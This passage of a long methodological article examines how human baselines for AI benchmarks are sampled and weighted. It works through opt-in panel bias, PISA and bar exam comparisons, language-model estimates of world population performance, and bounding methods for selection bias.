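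Errors were larger within some groups. For adults under 30, the opt-in samples' average error was 11.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the probability panels. Dutwin (2025), who runs the probability panel AmeriSpeak and also has an interest in the comparison, writes that opt-in estimates are often close for the whole country but less stable for subgroups. This is a problem for reweighting, which relies on accurate answers within each group.

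Some of the error among young adults came from bogus respondents, and weighting cannot correct false answers. Sen and Lahiri point out in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* that methods for reducing selection bias are reliable only if the responses are accurate. If a 50-year-old claims to be 22, weighting by age also gives that person the wrong weight.

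According to *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a review of the wider literature by Cornesse and colleagues concluded that weighting can reduce bias in some cases but is not enough to eliminate it.

### Which characteristics would help with a test of skill?

Weighting on a characteristic changes the average only if it is related both to taking part and to the score. For a characteristic that divides people into two groups, the change is easy to calculate:

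**change = (share of the panel − share of the population) × difference in average score**

For education in the example, this is 0.25 × 12 = 3 points. If the panel also had too many people from cities, but they scored the same as everyone else, weighting by place of residence would add noise without changing the average. Lee's *Propensity Score Adjustment as a Weighting Scheme for Volunteer Panel Web Surveys* similarly found that weighting reduced bias but increased variance, and that including characteristics closely related to the outcome was critical.

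Education is an obvious variable to reweight by, because it usually predicts test scores and panels have too many graduates. In Pew's September 2013 news quiz, website volunteers outscored a random sample by 3.4 questions out of 13. The share of graduates was 40 percentage points higher among the volunteers, but those graduates averaged only about 1.3 more correct answers than the other volunteers. Reweighting by education would therefore lower the volunteers' average by 0.40 × 1.3, or about half a question, which is only about 15% of the gap.

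Much of the error left after reweighting probably comes from interest in the news, which the census does not record, and some may come from volunteers who looked up answers. Among graduates alone, the volunteers led the random sample by about 15 percentage points, much more than the 6 points assumed in the graduate example.

Practice could also matter, since regular panel members have an advantage on familiar questions, but it would be hard to adjust for even with good data. Suppose 95% of adults have never taken a paid online study, but only 20 of the 1,000 panel members are taking their first. To match the population, each of those 20 people would need a weight of 47.5, and the other 980 would share the remaining 5% of the total weight. Kish's effective sample size would fall from 1,000 to about 22. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error would be about 6 points either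 way.

The newcomers might not be typical of the 95% either, because they have just chosen to join a panel. If the panel had no newcomers, the second assumption would fail and no weights could make the sample match.

Experience with AI may be more relevant than education to detecting AI-generated content. Russell and colleagues' results suggest that people who often use AI for writing are much better than others at recognising AI-written articles. Weighting a baseline for this experience would require population totals for how many adults often use AI for writing, and those totals would go out of date quickly as more people adopt AI. Pew Research Center similarly warns that weighting to old totals for party allegiance could hide real changes in opinion.

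Researchers could obtain some of the missing totals by asking a probability sample a few short questions about puzzles, paid studies and AI use. People in this reference sample would not have to take the test, because the method that Chen and colleagues propose needs only these characteristics from them. Romero and colleagues instead use language models to extrapolate from the groups tested to a wider population. A reference survey would measure habits better than motivation, because people can report how often they use AI more easily than how hard they would try on a test they have never seen. It would also overrepresent the kinds of people who answer surveys. If the reference sample has too many puzzle enthusiasts, weighting the panel to match it will leave too many in the baseline.

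## Can an AI system be compared with a whole population?

Reweighting uses a convenience sample's scores to estimate a population's. Another approach is to give AI systems a test that a probability sample has already taken.

### Tests that come with a population

The best-known example is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for 15-year-olds. According to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026), 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the latest test, representing about 33 million 15-year-olds in school.

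That is still far from all the world's teenagers. India does not take part, and China's results cover only Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, according to *China’s PISA toppers use less AI. Singapore students uses more* (2026). PISA also misses teenagers who have left school. Across OECD countries, one in five tested students is a low performer in science, maths and reading (OECD, 2026). OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* puts the share at 29% when it includes 15-year-olds outside PISA's coverage. The two figures are consistent if about 11% of 15-year-olds are outside that coverage and the OECD counts them all as low performers.

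Some of the chosen schools and students don't take part either. Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) quotes an OECD warning that incomplete responses from American schools may have biased the US results in an unknown direction.

The OECD has also given PISA questions to AI systems. GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered 85% of the reading questions and 84% of the science questions correctly, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*. It beat the average student in both subjects. In maths, the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that GPT-4 scored 40% and students scored 51%.

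Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *PISA-Bench*, tested 19 somewhat newer models on 122 PISA questions with images. To compare them with students, they estimated each model's score on the PISA scale using a Rasch model. This assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty:

**chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

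The chance of a correct answer is 50% if ability equals the question's difficulty, and 73% if ability is one unit higher. Students' results had already established the difficulty of some questions, so Haller and colleagues could estimate a model's ability from its answers.

The paper reports that the models did worse than students in maths, but its table shows the opposite for many of them. On the English-language questions, 11 of the 19 models scored above the 2022 US average of 465, including GPT-4o with 576. These estimates are very noisy, though, because difficulty values were available for only some of the questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered fewer of the 122 English-language questions correctly than GPT-4o (63% against 71%), yet its estimated maths score was higher, at 632. The tiny model SmolVLM2-256M scored 387 in English and 526 in Spanish, and the Spanish score would put it well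 above the average student in Spain.

Another problem with the comparison is contamination, which means the model saw the test questions during training. All 122 questions are public and date from 2012 or earlier. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a fifth of a test and can solve half of the remaining questions. It would score 60% and appear to beat students who average 51%, although it would get only 50% on new questions.

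Haller and colleagues checked for contamination by removing the images. One model's accuracy fell from 60% to 35%, and they conclude that the models had not been trained on the test. The fall shows that the model relied heavily on the images. But 35% is still 10 points above the guessing rate for a question with four options, so the model may have remembered some answers or ruled out implausible ones. The check also covered only two small models and did not include GPT-4o.

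The models also did not take quite the same test as the students. Haller and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword the questions and to add multiple-choice options where the originals had none. The models wrote their own answers in the main results, but the options would matter in any comparison that showed them. Suppose 40% of students can solve a question that requires a written answer. If it had four options and everyone else guessed, 55% would get it right. A model that scored 50% on the multiple-choice version would beat the students' recorded 40%, but not the 55% they would have scored on that version.

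For adults, the closest equivalent to PISA is the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). Patel's *OECD finds ‘significant improvements’ in young adults English and maths* reports that it assessed 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries in 2023. *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024) explains that they took the tests at home. Apart from the age limit, the population surveyed in each country is close to the "all adults in one country" that the invented reasoning test needed. But Patel reports a response rate of only 38% in England, so even these results depend partly on weighting.

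The OECD's figures for AI on PIAAC come from experts' opinions in 2021 on whether computers could solve the test questions. From these opinions, the OECD's *Is education losing the race with technology?* estimates that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57–88% in numeracy. The experts also expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026. Today's models may well be able to, but showing this would require giving them the questions under conditions similar to those the adults had.

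A national exam can provide a human baseline without sampling, because the results of everyone who took it are on record. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) compared 20 models with the more than 4 million people who took Brazil's university entrance exam in 2024. All 20 beat the average in humanities, natural sciences and languages, and the best, OpenAI's o3, scored at least 94% in every subject. The baseline covers university applicants, not Brazilians in general. Applicants probably know more of the school curriculum than the average adult does, so the models' lead over all adults would probably be larger.

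### One bar exam score, four percentiles

Complete records still leave the question of which test-takers to compare an AI system with. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% on the Uniform Bar Exam, which people take to qualify as lawyers in much of the United States. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, compared the same result with several groups:

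| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the exam in February in Illinois | About 90th | Not given |
| People who took it in July | Below 69th | About 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers were the same in every row. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* explains that the February percentile is so high because many people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than other test-takers.

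The mix of first-time and repeat test-takers can substantially change a score's percentile. Suppose GPT-4's score beats 62% of first-time test-takers and 97% of people retaking the exam. If 80% of the people at a sitting are there for the first time, the score is at the 69th percentile (0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 97). If only 20% are, it is at the 90th.

Martínez had to estimate some of these percentiles using statistical assumptions. The researchers who originally tested GPT-4 on the exam reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Whatever the exact figures, GPT-4 could do better than 90% of February test-takers without doing better than 90% of all people who take the bar exam.

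For a claim about lawyers, the most relevant group is the people who passed the exam. GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of that group overall and near the bottom on essays, which are arguably the part most like legal work. Newer models would presumably do better against all four groups, but their percentiles would still depend on which group they were compared with.

### Asking language models how the world would do

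Nobody has given a reasoning test to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate how such a sample would have done.

The questions came from five sources. Two are school tests, PISA and TIMSS (an international maths and science test for children aged about 9 to 14). Two are reasoning tests, one from ICAR, a free collection, and one from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The fifth is ReliabilityBench, a set of questions that 189 people in the United States and Britain answered.

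For each question, Romero and colleagues gave a language model a description of the people who had taken the test, the question, the correct answer and the share of people who got it right. They asked the model to estimate what share of the world's population would get it right under similar conditions. In one PISA question, for example, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The model had to adjust that figure for differences in age, health, education and forgetting, among other things.

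Post-stratification needs participants from every group in the population, but a language model can produce an estimate even for groups with no participants, such as 70-year-old farmers in a country where nobody took the test. That estimate is based on whatever the model learned about such people in training.

The purpose of these estimates is to create a common scale for AI systems and people:

**level = −log_B(share of the world's population that would succeed)**

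With a base B of 10, a question that 10% of humanity could answer is at level 1, and one that 1% could answer is at level 2. Romero and colleagues fitted a separate base for each kind of ability, about 1.3 for spatial reasoning and 32 for "volume", which reflects how long a task takes. Going up one level therefore cuts the share of people who succeed by about a fifth in spatial reasoning and by 97% in volume. Errors in the estimates for the world's population would distort these bases and therefore any comparison between AI and people.

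### What the validation tested

Since nobody knows how the world's population would do, Romero and colleagues checked their method on a smaller problem. They gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as men or the students of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate among everyone who took the test. The last column of the table shows the average error with no adjustment, assuming everyone did as well as the subgroup.

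| Test | Average error of the five models | Average error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 points | 6.8 points |
| PISA | 8.7–11.2 points | Not reported |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points |

On ICAR, the language models removed between 37% and 56% of the error. On TIMSS, three of the five did worse than no adjustment, and the other two did only slightly better. The unadjusted rates also correlated more strongly with the true rates (0.83) than any model's estimates did (0.53–0.71). The TIMSS comparison is rough because the two columns cover different sets of countries, but it gives little reason to think the adjustment helped.

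The ICAR result is better, but the task was easier than estimating the world's success rate, because each subgroup was part of the group whose rate the model had to predict. Suppose two-thirds of the participants are women, who average 60%, and the men average 66%. The overall average is then 62%, so using the women's score for the whole group gives an error of only 2 points, although women and men differ by 6. The ICAR participants are also part of the world's population, but they number about 242,000, or roughly 0.003% of it, so this overlap gives almost no help in estimating the world's score.

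A more serious problem is that everyone in the validation had taken the test. The models predicted some participants' results from those of others, so the validation could not show whether the models can correct for selection bias.

That bias is probably large in some of these data. The main ICAR sample consists of volunteers who visited a personality-testing website, with an average age of 26 and about three-quarters in the United States. UK Biobank invited millions of people aged 40 to 69, and only about one in 20 joined. A language model may lower its estimate for the world because volunteers tend to be unusual, but the validation did not test whether this adjustment is the right size.

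The models' answers about the world suggest that at least some of them do not estimate its success rates accurately. DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 3 had the same average error in the ICAR validation, 4.3 points. When Romero and colleagues asked about the world's population, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the participants' success rates by an average of 17 points, and Grok's by 34. (Romero and colleagues call these differences "calibration errors", but they can't be errors in the usual sense, because the world's true success rates are unknown.) The two models' estimates must therefore have differed from each other by at least 17 points on average, and their validation errors give no reason to prefer either.

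The method also seems to work worst for much of the world. Romero and colleagues divided the TIMSS countries into two clusters. In one, which included the United States, England and Australia, the estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the true success rates. In the other, which included Singapore, Korea, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02. They argue that this pattern proves the method's unreliability isn't random, since it gets worse as cultural distance increases. That may be right, but most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking and Western countries where the method did best.

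A better test would give the models volunteers' scores and ask them to estimate the scores of a probability sample that had answered the same questions. Pew's 2013 news quizzes collected both kinds of scores, but a new test would need unpublished results that the models could not have seen in training. Without such a test, the world estimates are too uncertain to show whether an AI system is above or below the human average, unless its lead is very large.

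### Adults who finished school

Burnell and colleagues propose testing people directly. They limit their sample to adults who finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States) because they want to know how well AI will do in real-world situations. These situations often require knowledge and abilities that develop fully only in adulthood and that formal education usually improves.

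Requiring people in the sample to have finished upper secondary school is reasonable for predicting usefulness at work, but it changes what "human level" means. Suppose an AI system outscores 60% of adults who finished upper secondary school and 90% of those who did not. In a country where 40% of adults did not finish, the system outscores 72% of all adults but only 60% of the proposed population. The requirement makes little difference in countries where nearly everyone finishes school and a large difference where most people do not. Summaries can also easily omit it. In their public announcement of the framework, Burnell and colleagues describe the sample simply as "a demographically representative sample of adults".

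"Demographically representative" is also vague, because the proposal does not specify a country, a language, the characteristics the sample should match or a way of recruiting people. The "representative" Prolific sample that scored 21 points above American adults on questions about online privacy would fit the description as well as a random sample would.

How Burnell and colleagues plan to use the sample also matters. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and would calculate the share of people that a system outperforms on each. They write that a system above the median on all ten would match "at least 50% of the human sample". But if the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities do tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but it is still likely to be well below half.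 A system that narrowly failed this standard could therefore have a stronger overall profile than most people in the sample.

The framework, published in March 2026, contains no human scores, and its example profiles are hypothetical. Google DeepMind launched a $200,000 competition alongside it to design tests for five of the ten faculties. It asked entrants for tests but not for data from a representative sample of people, so the competition alone would not have produced the baseline. It is unclear whether anyone has collected such a baseline since.

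Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a similar standard with a different method. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", but do not specify what qualifications such a person has. A system can score up to 10% in each of ten areas, and a total of 100% counts as general intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

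GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57% of the available points, not that it outperformed 57% of adults. An actual well-educated adult might also score below 100%. The example questions include the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a way of posing figures) in ancient sculpture. Few people could answer all three. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they don't want to compare AI with the combined knowledge of all educated people, but a perfect score could require nearly that much knowledge unless the pass mark in each area is lenient. Giving the same tasks to a sample of educated adults would show how high the standard is.

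### Should the yardstick be the whole world?

The main argument for using the world population as the baseline is that it would give every benchmark the same reference point. At present, a model can be "above human level" on a test that crowdworkers took and "below human level" on an equally difficult test that experts took. Romero and colleagues compare their proposal to the metre and the Celsius degree, which are partly arbitrary units that people can use to measure any length or temperature once they agree on them. Researchers could place students, lawyers and AI systems on the same scale and still report how each group differs from the others. A world baseline would also stop researchers from treating a few hundred people in rich countries as representative of humanity.

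Romero and colleagues acknowledge several objections. Large countries such as India and China would dominate the average, and small countries and minorities would have little influence on it. The population would also include babies and people with cognitive decline, so AI could reach "human level" more easily than if researchers compared it with healthy, educated adults. The reference point would also move. If more people learned algebra, the same algebra question would drop to a lower level.

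The comparison with the metre also has a weakness. A metre is useful because different laboratories can measure it and get almost exactly the same length, whereas two language models estimating humanity's success rate on the same questions differed by at least 17 points on average. Agreeing to use the world's population would settle which people the claim is about, but not how well they would score.

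A narrower population that someone has tested is more useful for now, and researchers may not have to choose one. PIAAC records participants' age and education as well as their scores. If an AI system answered the same questions under similar conditions, researchers could use the same data to compare it with all adults aged 16 to 65 in a country, with those who finished upper secondary school, or with graduates. Each comparison would give a different percentile, as with the bar exam, but readers could see them all and check which one a headline had used.

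## Which claims about people in general are justified?

The best argument for convenience samples is that experiments usually give similar results on MTurk and on probability samples. In *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, Coppock (2018) took 12 survey experiments that other researchers had run on probability samples and repeated them on MTurk. Most tested whether an argument or a piece of information could change people's views on subjects such as gun control, immigration or the death penalty.

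Across 40 effects, the correlation between the original estimates and the MTurk estimates was 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original samples, 18 were also significant on MTurk, each in the same direction as the original.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, looked at groups within the samples, such as women, Republicans and people over 60, using 27 pairs of experiments with 101,745 responses. In 393 comparisons of the same group in both samples, the effects differed significantly 59 times, or 15%. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so some of the differences were probably real. Again, none of the significant effects had opposite signs.

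Their explanation is that these treatments had much the same effect on everyone. If an argument moves every group's opinion by the same amount, it doesn't matter which groups are in the sample. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first seemed. Coppock also tested directly whether effects varied between people, and reported that his test had about an 80% chance of detecting moderate variation and a 60% chance of detecting variation half as large. In *Errata*, he corrects these figures to about 61% and 15%.

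Effects also sometimes carry over less well. Coppock cites an earlier comparison by Krupnikov and Levine, who used treatments they expected to affect some groups more than others. The correlation between their two samples was only 0.41. Peyton (2020) repeated older experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic and found effects in the same direction but smaller, partly because the mix of participants had changed.

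### Effects and levels

Even if the results of every experiment on convenience samples carried over perfectly to people in general, this would not justify using a convenience sample as a human baseline. A human baseline is a score, while these experiments measure the difference in scores between two groups of participants. That difference can be the same in a convenience sample and in the general population even if their scores differ.

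Suppose researchers test whether a short tutorial helps people spot AI-generated images. With or without the tutorial, their volunteers score 6 points higher than the population would. An AI detector scores 63% on the same images.

| | Population | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tutorial | 55% | 61% |
| Accuracy with the tutorial | 60% | 66% |
| Effect of the tutorial | +5 points | +5 points |
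| Detector's lead over people who had the tutorial | +3 points | −3 points |

Researchers can measure the tutorial's effect correctly with these volunteers, because the volunteers' 6-point advantage is in both of their scores and disappears when the researchers subtract one from the other. Comparing the volunteers with the detector gives the wrong result for people in general, because the advantage raises only the human score. Coppock likewise writes that generalising from an experiment depends on the differences between outcomes, "not their levels".

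The bias may not cancel as fully on a test of skill. If the volunteers had averaged 97% without the tutorial, they could have gained at most 3 points from it, even if the population gained 5. Coppock and his colleagues mainly studied attitudes, so their results can't show how often effects on test scores generalize to the population.

### What different claims require

Claims about people differ in how much they depend on who took the test. The table starts with the least demanding.

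| Claim | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Some people can do a task | "People can solve this puzzle" | Enough successes to rule out luck and outside help |
| One condition is harder than another | "Fakes are easier to spot in video than in text" | A difference that is similar across groups of people |
| The average person gets a certain score | "Adults average 64%" | A probability sample, or weighting with defensible assumptions |
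| An AI system is at a certain percentile | "The model outscores 86% of adults" | The same, for the whole distribution of scores |

A claim that some people can do a task does not require a representative sample, so the ARC Prize Foundation can call its puzzles solvable by humans after testing people in one city. The same evidence can refute a claim that nobody can do the task. But the failure of 500 ordinary participants does not show that nobody would succeed. To support that claim, researchers would have to test the people most likely to succeed, as Russell and colleagues did when they looked for people exceptionally good at recognising AI-written articles.

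Convenience samples are safer evidence of which condition is harder than of how much harder it is. In the test with political speeches, both groups did better on video with sound and subtitles than on transcripts, but the difference was 28 points for the Prolific recruits and 39 points for the website visitors.

A claim about how well the average adult performs requires an accurate estimate of that average, and the estimate contains all of the sample's selection bias. Weighting can justify the claim only if participants perform like other people with the same measured characteristics. A claim that a model is above average is easier to justify, because a rough estimate of the average is enough if the model's lead is large.

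### Why a percentile is harder to establish

The invented reasoning test shows how sensitive percentiles are. The model scores 80%, and the 500 participants average 64% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The model is therefore 16/15, or about 1.07, standard deviations above their average. If the participants' scores follow a bell curve, the model is at the 86th percentile.

This percentile describes the participants. If the population would average 70%, the model is at the 75th percentile of the population, and if it would average 58%, the model is at the 93rd. In each case the participants' average differs from the population's by 6 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, which is slightly less than the self-selection effect among the Danish men. The model is above the population average in both cases.

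The spread of scores matters too. Participants may be more alike than the population, for example if a panel has few people with very little education. The table shows the model's percentile for several combinations of average and spread:

| Population average | Standard deviation of 12 | Standard deviation of 15 | Standard deviation of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 97th | 93rd | 86th |
| 64% | 91st | 86th | 79th |
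| 70% | 80th | 75th | 69th |

Even if the average is exactly right, the model could be anywhere from the 79th to the 91st percentile. It is above average in all nine cases.

Luck on a short test also affects the percentile. With about 30 questions, chance gives each person's score a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the recorded scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard deviation of people's underlying accuracy is only 12, because 12² + 9² = 15². If the model's 80% is an average over many runs, luck hardly affects it, and the model is at the 86th percentile of recorded scores but the 91st percentile of underlying accuracy. A report should specify which percentile it means.

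If scores don't follow a bell curve, a model that scores above average may not outscore most people. If 80% of people scored 85% and the rest scored 20%, the average would be 72%. A model that scored 80% would then be 8 points above average but would outscore only a fifth of people. Scores on some AI benchmarks are far from a bell curve. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, many MTurk workers solved all or none of their tasks.

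### How large a bias would overturn the claim?

Researchers can't measure selection bias from the scores alone, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to make a claim false. Assuming that scores on the reasoning test follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, each claim in the table would be false if the participants scored lower than the population by more than the amount in the last column of its row.

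| Claim about the model | Highest population average at which it holds | Bias needed to overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | 80% | 16 points |
| In the top quarter | 69.9% | 5.9 points |
| In the top fifth | 67.4% | 3.4 points |
| In the top 15% | 64.5% | 0.5 points |

Half a point is less than the margin of error from chance alone, which is about 1.3 points for 500 people. The participants' scores therefore can't establish that the model is in the top 15%, even if selection caused no bias.

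A bias of 16 points would put the average participant at about the 14th percentile of the population. Groups recruited in different ways have differed by 14 points on transcripts of political speeches and by 11 on vocabulary, so a 16-point gap is possible, but it would take an unusually weak sample. Online panels usually have too many graduates, which raises their scores, so "above average" is a reasonable conclusion here.

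The same calculation works for careless answers. If each question has four options, 29% of the participants would have to click at random to reduce a true average of 80% to 64%. Mercer's trap questions caught 18% of an opt-in sample, so the margin is narrower than the one for selection. Researchers who use a similar panel should check for random clicking before they rely on the model's lead.

For detection claims, the relevant bias is often that volunteers perform better than the public. Players of Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz scored about 10 points above chance. If volunteers for such quizzes are 10 points better than the public, the public would score no better than chance. Pew's news quizzes test a different skill, but volunteers beat a random sample on them by more than 20 points, which makes a 10-point bias plausible. The Microsoft quiz alone therefore does not show that the public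 can detect AI-generated images.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing people

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from what the data show without any assumption about people who did not respond. Suppose researchers draw a random sample and a share p of those selected take the test. The rest could have had any score between 0% and 100%, so the population average must lie between two extremes:

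**lowest possible average = p × participants' average**

**highest possible average = p × participants' average + (1 − p) × 100%**

If 60% of a random sample take the reasoning test and average 64%, the lowest possible average for the whole sample is 0.6 × 64 = 38.4%, and the highest is 38.4 + 40 = 78.4%. Sampling error would widen this range by about a point at each end if 600 people took part. The model's 80% is therefore above average even if everyone who stayed away would have got every question right. As long as more than about 56% of the sample took part, the conclusion would hold whatever the others would have scored.

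Manski gives a similar formula for shares of the population. If 86% of the participants score below the model, between 51.6% and 91.6% of the population would too. The model therefore outscores more than half the population, but its percentile could be anywhere from about the 52nd to the 92nd.

LeGris and colleagues calculated how far the MTurk workers who quit early could have moved the ARC-AGI-1 average. Their range covers only people who started the test.

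For an opt-in panel, the bounds are too wide to be useful. If 500 of a country's 250 million adults take the test, more than 99.999% of the scores are unknown, and the population average could be almost anything from 0% to 100%. Any narrower conclusion must rest on assumptions about untested people. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", a conclusion is less credible when it rests on stronger assumptions.

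### Adding assumptions a little at a time

Researchers can set limits, separately for each group, on how far the test scores of people who didn't take part could differ from participants' scores. This assumes less than treating participants as typical, but more than assuming nothing. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) sets such limits for people who don't respond to election polls.

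The panel of 1,000 people averaged 62.2% after weighting by education. If panel members could score up to 6 points higher or lower, on average, than other people with the same education, the population average could be anywhere from 56.2% to 68.2%, even before allowing for chance.

That range is still centered on the ordinary weighted estimate, but it is about six times as wide as the usual 95% confidence interval. The paper also combines the two kinds of error by adding the largest possible squared bias to the variance. Here the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the typical error could be as large as √(6² + 0.5²), or about 6.02 points, nearly all of it due to who took part.

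The 6-point limit is a judgement, and someone else might prefer 3 or 10. That is a weakness, but the usual interval also depends on a judgement that the difference is exactly zero. Stating the number lets readers replace it with their own. An AI system scoring 75% would be above average even with a limit of 12 points, whereas one scoring 64% would not be clearly above average even with a limit of 2 points.

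Many researchers dislike reporting ranges. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) attributes this to the scientific community and the public rewarding strong, simple findings. He calls the result "incredible certitude". One form is "wishful extrapolation", or using untenable assumptions to extend a finding beyond the data. Claiming from 500 panel members' scores alone that a model outscores 86% of adults would be a clear example.

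### An index of selection bias

Limits such as 6 points are easier to defend if they come from data. *Evaluating Pre-Election Polling Estimates Using a New Measure of Non-Ignorable Selection Bias* (West, 2022) describes an index that West and his colleagues developed. It uses the visible differences between a sample and the population to estimate how large the hidden differences might be.

Researchers first use characteristics such as education to predict each participant's score. They then calculate d, which is how far the sample's average predicted score is above the population's, measured in standard deviations of the predicted scores. They also need r, the correlation between the participants' predicted and actual scores, and a number φ between 0 and 1 that they have to assume. If φ is 0, taking part depends on the predicted score but not on the actual one. If φ is 1, it depends on the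 actual score alone. The estimated bias is:

**bias = standard deviation of scores × d × (φ + (1 − φ) × r) / (φ × r + (1 − φ))**

For the panel with too many graduates, d is about 0.51. The standard deviation of all the scores is about 16.1 points, since graduates and non-graduates have different averages, and r is about 0.365.

| φ | Taking part depends on | Estimated bias | Estimated population average |
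|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The score that education predicts | 3.0 points | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | The predicted and actual scores equally | 8.2 points | 57.0% |
| 1 | The actual score | 22.5 points | 42.7% |

At φ = 0, the index gives the same estimate as ordinary weighting. The other rows give the estimates if participants are also unusual in ways that education does not capture. The range is wide because education predicts scores poorly. With a better predictor, such as an earlier test, r would be closer to 1 and the three estimates would be closer together.

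West and his colleagues suggest 0.5 as a central value for φ. Yiadom and Andridge (2024) found in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model* that larger values often imply unrealistic behaviour. They studied people in the Household Pulse survey who had skipped questions about anxiety and depression. For φ to be 1, about 75% of the people with the most severe symptoms would have had to skip the questions, although only 18% of all participants did. Researchers can use checks like this to rule out the most extreme estimates.

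The index has a reasonable record. Boonstra, Little and colleagues (2021) found that it was more closely related to the true bias than other diagnostics, even when the assumed value of φ was wrong. Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*, applied the same approach to the two large surveys that overestimated COVID-19 vaccination. She found that it could have revealed the direction of the error and given useful limits on its size.

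West's own results are more mixed. In 11 of 18 election polls, adjustments based on the index removed bias better than ordinary weighting did, but in two polls every adjustment made the estimate worse. In another test, he treated the smartphone users in a large family survey as a convenience sample, so that he knew the true bias. The range from φ = 0 to φ = 1 contained the true bias for only 10 of 16 questions.

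Two features of the formula limit its use for human baselines. The estimated bias is always in the same direction as the bias that weighting removes, and at least as large. If panel members are more likely than the population to have degrees but don't try hard, the true average could be 68.2%, and no value of φ would give an estimate that high. The index is also zero whenever the sample matches the population on the predicted scores. A sample with perfect quotas for age, sex and ethnicity would therefore appear unbiased if researchers predicted scores from only those traits. That could be very misleading, because the "representative" Prolific sample scored 21 points above American adults.

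### What a report should include

Readers can do most of these calculations themselves if a report gives more than an average and a sample size. They need the standard deviation to work out how much bias would overturn a claim, and the full distribution of scores to check a percentile. To calculate bounds, they need to know how many people the researchers invited and excluded, and how many started and finished.

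Reports should also name the population that a claim is about. *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a proposal for psychology journals, points out that few papers do, and says that readers then have to assume the broadest possible generalisation. It recommends that every paper include a statement that identifies the target population and justifies applying the findings to it.

For the reasoning test, such a statement could describe the participants as 500 adult members of one opt-in panel. It could add that the kinds of question they found hardest will probably also be hardest for other adults, but that 64% is not an estimate of the average adult's score. This would take three sentences and make the company's headline claim about "humans" difficult to defend.

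*STREAM (ChemBio)* has more specific reporting requirements for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited and motivated them, which tools they could use, how much time they had, and how long they actually spent on a typical question. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still have a poor baseline.

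*STREAM* warns that participants who lack time, tools or motivation may make the baseline artificially low, which could lead developers to overstate a model's risk. In an advertisement, the same error would overstate the model's usefulness. A baseline that is too high would be more dangerous in a safety test, because a model that matches ordinary experts could still appear less capable than they are. A baseline of exceptional experts is therefore a cautious choice for a claim that AI has surpassed people, but not for a claim that a model is safe.

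Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard, which did not exist when the companies wrote them. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its chemical and biological tests. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three.

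When a report adds a human baseline from another source, the humans and the model may have taken different versions of the test. On one of the six tests, which covers virology, the experts had to find every correct answer to a question, while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one, although the questions also differed slightly. A gap of that size could account for much of a model's apparent lead over experts. Reports should state any differences between the human test and the AI test, as *STREAM* also requires.

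*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more recent proposal for AI evaluations in general, recommends trying out a test and calibrating its baselines before using it. A trial with a few dozen people could reveal confusing instructions or too short a time limit, but not selection bias if these people came from the same panel as the final sample.

### Is a better sample worth the cost?

Testing a probability sample is expensive, and many benchmarks stay useful for only a year or two. *STREAM* accepts cost as a reason for having no human baseline at all, but asks developers to explain the decision, ideally with a rough cost estimate. It also asks them to provide another point of comparison, such as a stronger AI model or a threshold set by a panel of experts.

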